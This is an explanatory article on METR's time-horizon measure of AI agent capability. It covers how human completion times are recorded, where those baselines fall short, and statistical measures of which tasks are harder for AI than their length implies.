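# Which task properties predict how much harder a task is for AI than for humans

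## What it means for a task to be harder for AI than for people

Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) often measure a task's difficulty by human completion time, which is how long a person with the relevant skills takes to finish it. This measure works fairly well, since AI systems almost always succeed at software tasks that take a person a few seconds and fail more often as the tasks lengthen to hours or days. But AI's success rate can differ a great deal between tasks that take people equally long, and researchers look for task properties that predict this difference. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can usually check the result.

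Two tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from METR, a research non-profit that gave three AI models real problems from one of its internal repositories. One problem was a crash that occurred when a stage of a data pipeline tried to save a plot to a path that did not exist. Another was to add simple comments across ten Python files. The repository's maintainers needed about 5 minutes for each, while outside contractors who had never seen the code took 81 minutes to fix the crash and 93 minutes to write the comments. Reviewers graded the AI solutions from 0 to 1, as they would grade a colleague's work. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts at the crash and 0 over eight attempts at the comments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.35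 and 0.45 on the crash, and both scored almost 0 on the comments.

These two tasks take about the same amount of time as each other, whether maintainers or contractors do them. Which of their properties predict that AI will succeed at one and fail at the other?

Two tasks are too few to settle that, so studies of the question measure many tasks and many agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and continue. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory. In METR's simplest scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. A task suite is a set of tasks that researchers use as one benchmark. An agent's success rate on a task is the share of its attempts that succeed.

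### The time-horizon model

Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks ranging from 1 minute to 30 hours, including a 9-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. RE-Bench consists of seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning. In one of them, a language model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) have been scrambled, and the solver has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) adds 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, based on their names.

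The first step is to time people. METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. These timings contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the results by a factor of 2.3.

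METR then has each agent attempt each task about eight times (later six) and counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, t is the task's human completion time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 0.5, so the time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent should succeed half the time. The fitting procedure estimates h and β separately for each agent. It gives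 less weight to each task in a large task family (a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes), because results within a family tend to be correlated.

Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. With natural logarithms, that ratio implies a β of about 0.86. An agent with this slope should succeed on 20% of tasks five times as long as its horizon, and on about 12% of tasks ten times as long.

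The horizon of o1 was about 39 minutes. If a task's length is the maintainers' 5 minutes, the formula predicts a success rate of about 85% on both the crash and the comments. If it is the contractors' time, the formula predicts about one in three on both. The actual grades were 0.875 and 0. Grades are not pass rates, so the comparison is rough, but timing the tasks differently would not fix the mismatch, because length is the only task property in the formula and two tasks of equal length always get the same prediction.

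That restriction is deliberate. The model is adapted from item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that use records of who solved which questions to estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time. This lets them express ability in minutes and hours, which are easy to interpret, and calculate it for one agent without reference to the others. However, it also requires them to assume that length is all that matters about a task.

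Time horizons have grown fast. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. METR later enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and used it to estimate a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The most capable models have since reached the limits of that suite. The newest entry on METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from May 8, 2026. METR warned with that entry that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the frontier on these tasks is probably around or beyond 16 hours, but there is no dependable figure. METR published a further assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's updated plot draws on much longer and more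 open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rate on each task over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of the time humans take. A straight line fits the data with an R² of about 0.83, so human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in success. This is a strong result for a single predictor, but they also note that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models".

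The two findings are compatible, mainly because the tasks range so widely in length. They run from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of size will separate easy tasks from hard ones over that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly every SWAA attempt, on 58% of HCAST and on 4% of RE-Bench. A line that matches those three success rates already explains much of the variation, and it could do so without distinguishing between any two one-hour HCAST tasks.

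Human time predicts AI difficulty less well within a narrower range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to the relation between human time and AI difficulty. Human time remained a good predictor overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Knowing that a task takes a person 20 minutes rather than 4 therefore hardly helps to predict whether an AI will complete it.

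Even over the full range, an R² of 0.83 can still leave large errors. With 17% of the variance unexplained, the typical error is about 41% of the original spread between tasks (the square root of 0.17). This is after averaging over models, which smooths out any single agent's results.

Human time is a much rougher predictor of whether a single agent will succeed on tasks near its own horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on human time, each of these tasks would be close to a coin toss, and six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout the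 data. Every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected from human time alone.

The variation around the curve is mostly not luck, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Different agents also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which suggests that the cause is at least partly in the task and not only in the weaknesses of a particular agent. Kwa and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Some of that agreement must come from length, because every model does worse on long tasks. But they also observed that a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for its length raises the estimated horizons of all models together, as one would expect if some tasks are harder for AI in general than their length implies.

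### Difficulty and the difference in difficulty

It is easy to confuse what makes a task hard for AI, what makes it hard for people, and what makes it harder for AI than for people.

Whether a task is hard for AI depends only on the agent's success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon will usually fail a 30-hour task; with the typical slope, the formula gives it about a 9% chance of success. Such a task is hard for AI, but it is hard for people to the same degree, which fully explains the agent's low chance of success.

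The time a task takes people captures only part of how difficult it is for them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, the host Daniel Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving an easy differential equation. Both may take about the same few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure, and that the intuition is closer to the number of actions a task requires. In practice, expertise isn't fully excluded. Rein mentioned a task of breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, where much of the challenge is knowing which published attack to adapt.

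Researchers measure the difference in difficulty by comparing AI's success rate on a task with the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans. The excess success rate is the observed rate minus the predicted one, so a negative value means the task is harder for AI than its length implies. Two of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues identify as hardest for AI relative to their length involve guessing a hidden function when probes must be used sparingly.

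A property can predict how often AI fails at a task without predicting how much harder the task is for AI than for people. Suppose that tasks with more files are harder for agents and slow people down in the same proportion. The number of files would then predict AI failure very well, but it wouldn't help predict the difference in difficulty between AI and people. Any property that is common in long tasks will look important until the analysis accounts for length.

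A property can also have little effect on the agent and a large effect on the person. When contractors worked on METR's internal code, they spent some of their time on unfamiliar tools and concepts, such as asking what DVC (a program for managing data) was or reminding themselves what bootstrapping meant. The AI models had this knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. A task full of unfamiliar tools can therefore seem easy for AI because it is slow for people. The comparison also depends on which people are timed. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same problems, and AI performance was worse than the maintainers' times would predict but roughly in line with the contractors'. Timing a different group changes the baseline, but it does not explain why o1 could repair the crash and could not write the comments.

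### Consequences for forecasts and for automation

Forecasts based on time horizons extend a trend from one set of tasks to work that may be quite different. The effect on a forecast depends on whether that difference makes work harder for AI by a constant factor or slows the rate of progress. In a simple calculation, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which would give a horizon of one working month after about 4.8 years. If real work is harder for AI by a constant factor of two, that date is 0.6 years later. If the doubling time on real work is instead twice as long, the delay is a further 4.8 years. A forecaster would therefore need to know which properties make work harder for AI, and whether agents are improving as quickly on tasks with those properties as on other tasks.

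The mix of tasks affects the estimates. When METR revised its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. Correcting the trend for another mix of tasks, such as the work of a particular profession, requires knowing which task properties are responsible. Rein said in the interview that METR was looking for such properties.

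An average for tasks of a given length is of limited use to someone deciding what to delegate to an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Its estimates by type of work range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These categories are not matched for length, so some of the gap may exist because serving code takes people longer to write. A manager could plan by task length alone if it explained the whole gap, but would also need to consider the type of task if a gap remained between tasks of equal length.

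## Establishing how long a task takes a person

An error in the recorded human time for a task creates a false difference between AI and people. If a task takes people four hours but is recorded as taking one, an agent with a two-hour horizon will fail at it more often than not, and the failure will look like a weakness specific to AI when the task was just longer than recorded. Doubling every recorded time in a suite does little harm, because it also doubles the agents' horizons and leaves the comparison between tasks intact. Errors that affect some tasks more than others are worse, because if they correlate with a property of the tasks, that property will seem to explain why AI fails.

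### Who attempts the task and what they know

Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 baselines (timed human attempts), which took 2,529 hours in total. METR staff made 249 of them on the very short SWAA tasks, using a web app that stopped timing when they answered. Outside professionals made the other 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 of those succeeded. These professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On RE-Bench they could also use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores that agents have to match.

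METR watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two ten-minute tasks could therefore contain 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work. This variation in overhead may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found human time so uninformative for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

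Skilled baseliners finish sooner than an average engineer would, while people who are new to a project take longer than its regular staff. METR's comparison on its own repository shows how much being new to a project can slow people down. It covered five issues (requests for a fix or a change), one of which METR split in two. Maintainers gave each solution 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could accept it as it stood.

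| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's grade | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: crash on a missing path | 5 | 81 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8: reweighting runs in a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | not timed | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (slight variant) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
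| 10 | 20 | not timed | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. The low end of that range comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution was not acceptable as submitted. On the other three issues, contractors were 14 to 19 times slower.

A rough calculation for o1 shows why Kwa and colleagues found that contractor times predicted AI success better than maintainer times. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the typical slope, the maintainers' times imply an average success rate of about 80% on the four issues that both groups attempted, while the contractors' times imply about 33%. The average grade was 0.43. Issue 11 was the simplest for maintainers, who needed less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in 30 runs. Those failures are less surprising given that the contractor took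 93 minutes.

The gap between the two groups is also fairly constant in minutes. Contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than maintainers on each of the four issues, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. Four issues are very few, but the pattern is consistent with newcomers needing a roughly fixed amount of time to learn their way around a codebase. That extra time would make a short task take many times longer, but would add only a small fraction to the length of a long one.

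METR saw a similar pattern when it checked the time labels of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Four tasks labelled as under 15 minutes took METR's own baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, but METR's analysis had counted tasks with that label as taking 3.9 minutes. Two tasks labelled as one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected.

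The error on short tasks was large enough to distort the results for whole models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes respectively. The weaker model's horizon depended on the easy tasks, whose recorded times were too short. Progress also looked faster on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest the recorded times as a possible cause of that gap.

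METR addresses this by stating which people its times describe. HCAST tasks need little background, so the gap between insiders and outsiders should be smaller on them than on the internal issues. METR still says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

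### Failed attempts and averages

Counting only successful attempts, as METR does, makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100. METR's human attempts mostly stopped at eight hours, so the successful ones would average about the same time on both tasks, although the second task is far longer.

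Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts because measuring how success rises with time on every task would have taken many more baselines, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues accept that the recorded lengths of long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time, may be too short.

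The bias matters more for comparing tasks than for measuring the overall trend. When a task depends partly on a good guess, the lucky people finish early and the others drop out, so the recorded time comes only from the lucky ones. An agent that guesses no better than a person will then seem to find the task harder than people do.

One correction is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has had the outcome being studied. It would treat a failed attempt of three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that this would lengthen the measured times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

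Another option is to fit a success curve to people as well. This gave METR's baseliners a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* still uses these data and defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

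The crossing point is extremely sensitive to how well people perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from the result for Claude Opus 4.5, but its author reports in a comment that the figure would fall to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Counting people's failures is reasonable in principle, but these failures reflect the baseliners' motivation too much to serve as a standard for AI.

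The choice of average has a smaller effect. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by ratios, and because it predicts AI performance better. Switching to the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to METR.

### Witkin's criticism of the baselines

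Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times are too weak to support the conclusions people draw from them. METR recruited HCAST's 140 baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its time-horizon study used only about three successful attempts per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers, let alone people in general. He also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, at $50 to $100, so they earned more by working slowly.

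The pay scheme also rewarded speed. Each baseliner who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task with an average of four hours, someone on $100 an hour would earn $100 by taking an extra hour, but could lose $400 by no longer being the fastest. Someone with no chance of being the fastest would still have a reason to work slowly, so the scheme weakens Witkin's objection but doesn't fully answer it.

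METR's sample is narrow, but if its contacts are all faster than typical engineers by the same factor, tasks can still be compared with each other, even though the horizons are wrong for typical engineers. The small sample does affect those comparisons, because with only a few people per task, chance makes some tasks look too long and others too short. If single attempts typically differ by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used for the spread between people, an average of three attempts would still typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. Two tasks with the same recorded time could easily differ by a factor of two in their true length.

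METR has defended its choices as reasonable judgment calls and considers consistency most important. It agrees that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that other conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Its main defense is that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so random errors in individual times hardly affect the growth trend. This is a good argument for the trend, but a much weaker one for a study of why one two-hour task is harder for AI than another, because those tasks are similar in length.

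### Estimates in place of measurements

METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, so it estimated their times. It based the estimates on how long similar tasks took and on the lengths of quality-assurance runs, in which someone worked through the task under looser conditions.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, written by a task contributor, describes how METR estimated the time a person needs for one task. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both were paid more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but distrusts the arrangement. The resulting data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

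When the contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, the growth trend barely changed. The contributor suggests one reason: agents failed almost all of those tasks, so it made little difference whether the recorded time was 10 hours or 18. Errors in the estimates will matter more once agents begin to succeed at tasks of that length. In a reply to the post, one of the study's authors wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and wished it had baselines for every task.

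Most of the longest tasks in the suite now have estimated human times rather than measured ones. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and only five of the 31 have measured times. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in the long estimates could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. If an estimator overlooks a difficulty that people would also run into, the estimate will be too short, and the task will look harder for AI relative to people than it is.

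### Price, cost and other yardsticks

Estimating a task's length from its market price would avoid the need to time anyone. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, which paid out more than $1 million in total. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and AI to fail at them more often. METR could not explain the lack of correlation. A price also reflects the client's budget and urgency, which may have little to do with how hard the work is.

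In 2026, researchers at Fulcrum, an AI evaluation group, proposed measuring a task by the total cost of the human and AI labor it takes. The human cost is hours multiplied by an hourly rate, and the AI cost is the money spent on running the model. People could then use agents as they normally do, which matters because few are willing to spend days on a software task without them. This measure can also cover several people working together, and it counts an expert's hour as worth more than a beginner's.

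Combined cost changes as AI gets cheaper and better, even if the task stays the same. The Fulcrum researchers suggest keeping separate sets of tasks for separate periods. A more basic problem for comparing AI with people is that combined cost already depends on AI's ability. A task's combined cost can be low because agents handle it well, even if a person alone would find it hard.

METR has tried to keep the two costs separate. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The metric compares AI with people directly, but only on tasks where small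 gains are possible and measurable.

The Fulcrum researchers also recommend recording several attributes of each task instead of relying on one. They suggest starting with labor cost, elapsed time on similar real work, the value of a solution, and how much information a person gave the AI when the two did the task together. Researchers could then check which attributes predict success and look for a pattern in the failures that remain unexplained. Several attributes are harder to interpret than task length alone, because most people have some idea of how many two-hour tasks their job contains but no comparable feel for a list of eight scores.

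### Testing whether human time is sufficient

The Fulcrum proposal includes a test of whether human time is enough by itself. Human time is sufficient, in the statistical sense, if

true difficulty = f(human time) + ε

where f is any fixed function and ε is random variation unrelated to the task's other properties. The function need not be a straight line, so a curved f can allow for the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

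If the time a task takes a person is enough to predict whether an AI agent will succeed at it, no other property of the task should improve the prediction, and it should not matter which two-hour tasks a benchmark contains. If agents fail more often on tasks with vague goals than on clear tasks of the same length, human time is not enough, and a benchmark of mostly clear tasks will overstate what agents can do in ordinary work.

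Either result of the test can be misleading. A benchmark with hardly any vague tasks cannot show how vagueness affects AI, so human time may pass the test there and fail it on real work. Human time can also fail because it was recorded inaccurately. Suppose the number of files in a task affects AI only by making the work longer. With accurate times, the file count would not improve predictions of success, but with inaccurate times it will, because it provides information about the true length that the records lack.

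### When tasks are too long to time

Paying several people to spend weeks on the same task is rarely practical, so researchers increasingly estimate how long a task would take instead of timing people. OpenAI, for example, sorts its internal research tasks by estimated hours. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks rated at four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

Researchers can check an estimate against work people have already finished. For the training contest, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% gain, though METR regards the figure as very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, which an estimate covering only the steps in the final solution would leave out.

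Statistical models can also account for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis treated each time as a range instead of an exact number, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. METR (2026) has also considered a model that lets a task's difficulty for AI differ from its baseline time. It had not fully explored this, but thought it unlikely to move the horizons outside their existing confidence intervals. Comparing tasks with such a model would still require some measured human times, because AI results alone cannot show whether a task is unusually hard for AI or just long.

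## Calculating the difference between expected and actual AI success

The excess success rate is the simplest of several measures of the gap between an agent's observed success rate on a task and the rate predicted by the agent's fitted curve. In the formulas below, S is the observed success rate, P is the predicted rate and n is the number of attempts. A positive value always means that the task is easier for AI than its length implies.

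| Measure | Formula | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Excess success rate | S − P | 0.27 (27 percentage points) |
| Relative excess | (S − P) / P | 1.16 |
| Pearson residual | (S − P) / √(P(1 − P)/n) | 1.8 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(S/(1 − S)) − ln(P/(1 − P)) | 1.2 |

Suppose an agent has a 60-minute horizon and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. This is roughly the average slope for METR's software tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. It is equivalent to the 0.86 above, which used natural logarithms. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted log-odds of success are −1.2 and P is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. If the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, S is 50% and the excess is 27 percentage points.

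The curve predicts 50% success at 60 minutes, so this four-hour task is as hard for this agent as a typical one-hour task. In general, a task of length t whose log-odds of success differ from the prediction by d is as hard as a typical task of length t × 2^(−d/β), which here is 240 × 2^(−2) = 60 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues call two of these measures "excess success rate". They use the plain difference, S − P, in their plot of success against messiness (a count of real-world complications in a task), and the relative excess in their correlations between models. The Pearson residual divides the difference by the variation expected from chance, so the same gap counts for more when the prediction is close to 0% or 100%. Ben Snodin's *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses the plain difference with the opposite sign, P − S, averaged over four recent models. Snodin also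 tried the Pearson residual, which did not meaningfully change the results.

The plain difference has a convenient property that follows from how METR fits the curve. The values of h and β that make the observed results most likely also satisfy two equations:

Σ w(S − P) = 0 and Σ w(S − P) log t = 0

The sums run over all the tasks an agent attempted, and w is the weight METR gives each task. The first equation means an agent's average excess over the whole suite is zero. The second means the excess has no overall linear trend with the logarithm of task length, so a property can't look important merely because it is more common in long tasks.

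The excess also cannot measure the effect of a property that all tasks in a suite share, because the first equation compares each task with others in the same suite. For example, if a program scores every task and this makes the tasks easier for AI, the agents will have longer horizons, but no task will have a higher excess as a result.

### Ceilings and the choice of agent

The same task can have quite different excess rates for different agents. Suppose the four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task for every agent, and all agents have the same slope.

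| Agent's horizon | Predicted success | Observed success | Excess (points) | Relative excess | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8% | 23% | 15 | 1.78 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 23% | 50% | 27 | 1.16 | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 77% | 27 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 16 hours | 77% | 92% | 15 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

Only the difference in log-odds stays the same across agents. The excess in points is largest for agents whose horizons are near the task's length, and the relative excess is about nine times as large for the weakest agent as for the strongest. If a study averages either excess over agents, its results will therefore depend on which agents it includes.

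This happens because success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. On a 15-minute task, the agent with a one-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 77%, so its excess must be between −77 and 23 points. On the four-hour task, the range is −23 to 77. A short task that is easier for AI than for people can therefore have only a small positive excess, and a long task that is harder for AI can have only a small negative one. Recent agents complete nearly all of METR's shortest tasks, which is why Snodin left out the SWAA tasks.

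Log-odds have no upper limit, but they are infinite when an agent succeeds or fails every time. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. Eight successes in eight attempts then give log-odds of ln(8.5/0.5), or 2.8. But this creates a limit that depends on the number of attempts, and a task that the agent would complete 90% of the time can get the same value as one it would never fail. The problem affects most of METR's data because an agent's attempts at a task usually all have the same result.

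On a multiple-choice task with four options, an agent that guesses will be right 25% of the time however hard the question is, and on a hard question this would look like a positive excess. METR's comparison of domains corrects for this with a parameter for the success rate from guessing. The original model has no such parameter, but Kwa and colleagues found that the omission matters only for the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

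### Noise in the observed and predicted rates

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/8), or about 18 points. The 27-point excess in the example could be luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 23% would succeed at least four times out of eight in about 9% of cases. In a suite of 200 tasks, a fair number would show gaps this large by chance.

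Averaging over agents reduces this noise. With four agents and eight attempts each, the standard error of the average falls to about 9 points. Averaging does not reduce errors in human timing, because every agent's prediction uses the same recorded time.

A twofold error in the recorded time moves the predicted success rate by up to about 15 percentage points. The effect is largest near the agent's horizon, where halving the length of a task raises the prediction from 50% to 65%. In the example, the excess would be 15 points if the task really took people two hours, and 36 if it took them eight.

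Errors of this size are common. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared repeated timings of the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For times that METR estimated without a successful baseline, 80% are within a factor of four. If the errors follow the lognormal distribution that Barry used, more than a third of individual human times and about half of the estimates are off by more than a factor of two.

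It is therefore risky to draw conclusions from one task's excess, although random errors matter less in an average over many tasks.

### Agreement between models

Kwa and colleagues found that the average correlation between models is 0.71 for raw success rates (0.73 in the paper's main text) and 0.38 for the relative excess. The correlation of 0.38 means that models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. If success depended only on task length and luck, this correlation should be close to zero, because one model's luck doesn't affect another's.

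Suppose each agent's excess is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part specific to that agent, and that the mix is the same for every agent. The correlation between two agents then equals the shared part's fraction of the variance, so the correlation of 0.38 would mean that about 38% of the variance is common to all agents. The remaining 62% would include luck and real differences between agents. More attempts per task would reduce the effect of luck and should raise the correlation.

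Task properties might explain this shared part, but some of it may have nothing to do with AI. An error in a task's recorded time shifts every model's prediction in the same direction, which would produce a positive correlation even if people and AI found exactly the same tasks hard.

The testing method could also have this effect. Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. A smooth curve can't follow this jump, so its predictions for tasks near the jump will be wrong in the same direction for many models. Most of the models also used the same scaffold, so if it handled a task badly, all of those models would succeed less often on that task.

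Using the relative excess makes the figure even harder to interpret. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task is 5%. One success in eight attempts gives a relative excess of 1.5, while no successes give −1. On a 15-minute task, the relative excess can't be higher than 0.3. A few lucky successes on very long tasks could therefore have a large effect on the correlation. Repeating the calculation with log-odds, and only on tasks that several people have completed, would give a better estimate of how much models agree.

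### Estimating difficulty from AI results

Item response theory (IRT) reverses the order of the calculation. It first estimates how hard each task is for AI, using only the record of which agents succeeded, and brings in human time afterwards. The most common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. If weak agents solve a task almost as often as strong ones, a is close to zero. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the results.

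The next step is to fit a line that predicts difficulty from human time:

b = c + k log t + r

The constants c and k describe the line, and the residual r is the part of a task's difficulty for AI that its length does not explain. A positive r means the task is harder for AI than its length implies, so comparing r with the excess success rate requires reversing the sign of r.

This method gives each task one difficulty instead of a separate excess for every agent. It is also less affected by ceilings, because a task that is trivial for the strongest agents may still separate the weaker ones. But it can't estimate the difficulty of a task that all or none of the agents solve without assumptions about which difficulties are plausible. It also needs a separate slope for every task, which Kwa and colleagues avoided because METR had far more tasks than agents.

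In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. They had results for only 51% of possible agent-task pairs, but this seems to have been enough. When they randomly deleted half of these results and refitted the model, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of more than 0.97 with the original ones.

On METR's tasks, estimated difficulty increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The R² is close to the 0.83 that Kwa and colleagues found using simple success rates, and the very wide range of task lengths raises both values.

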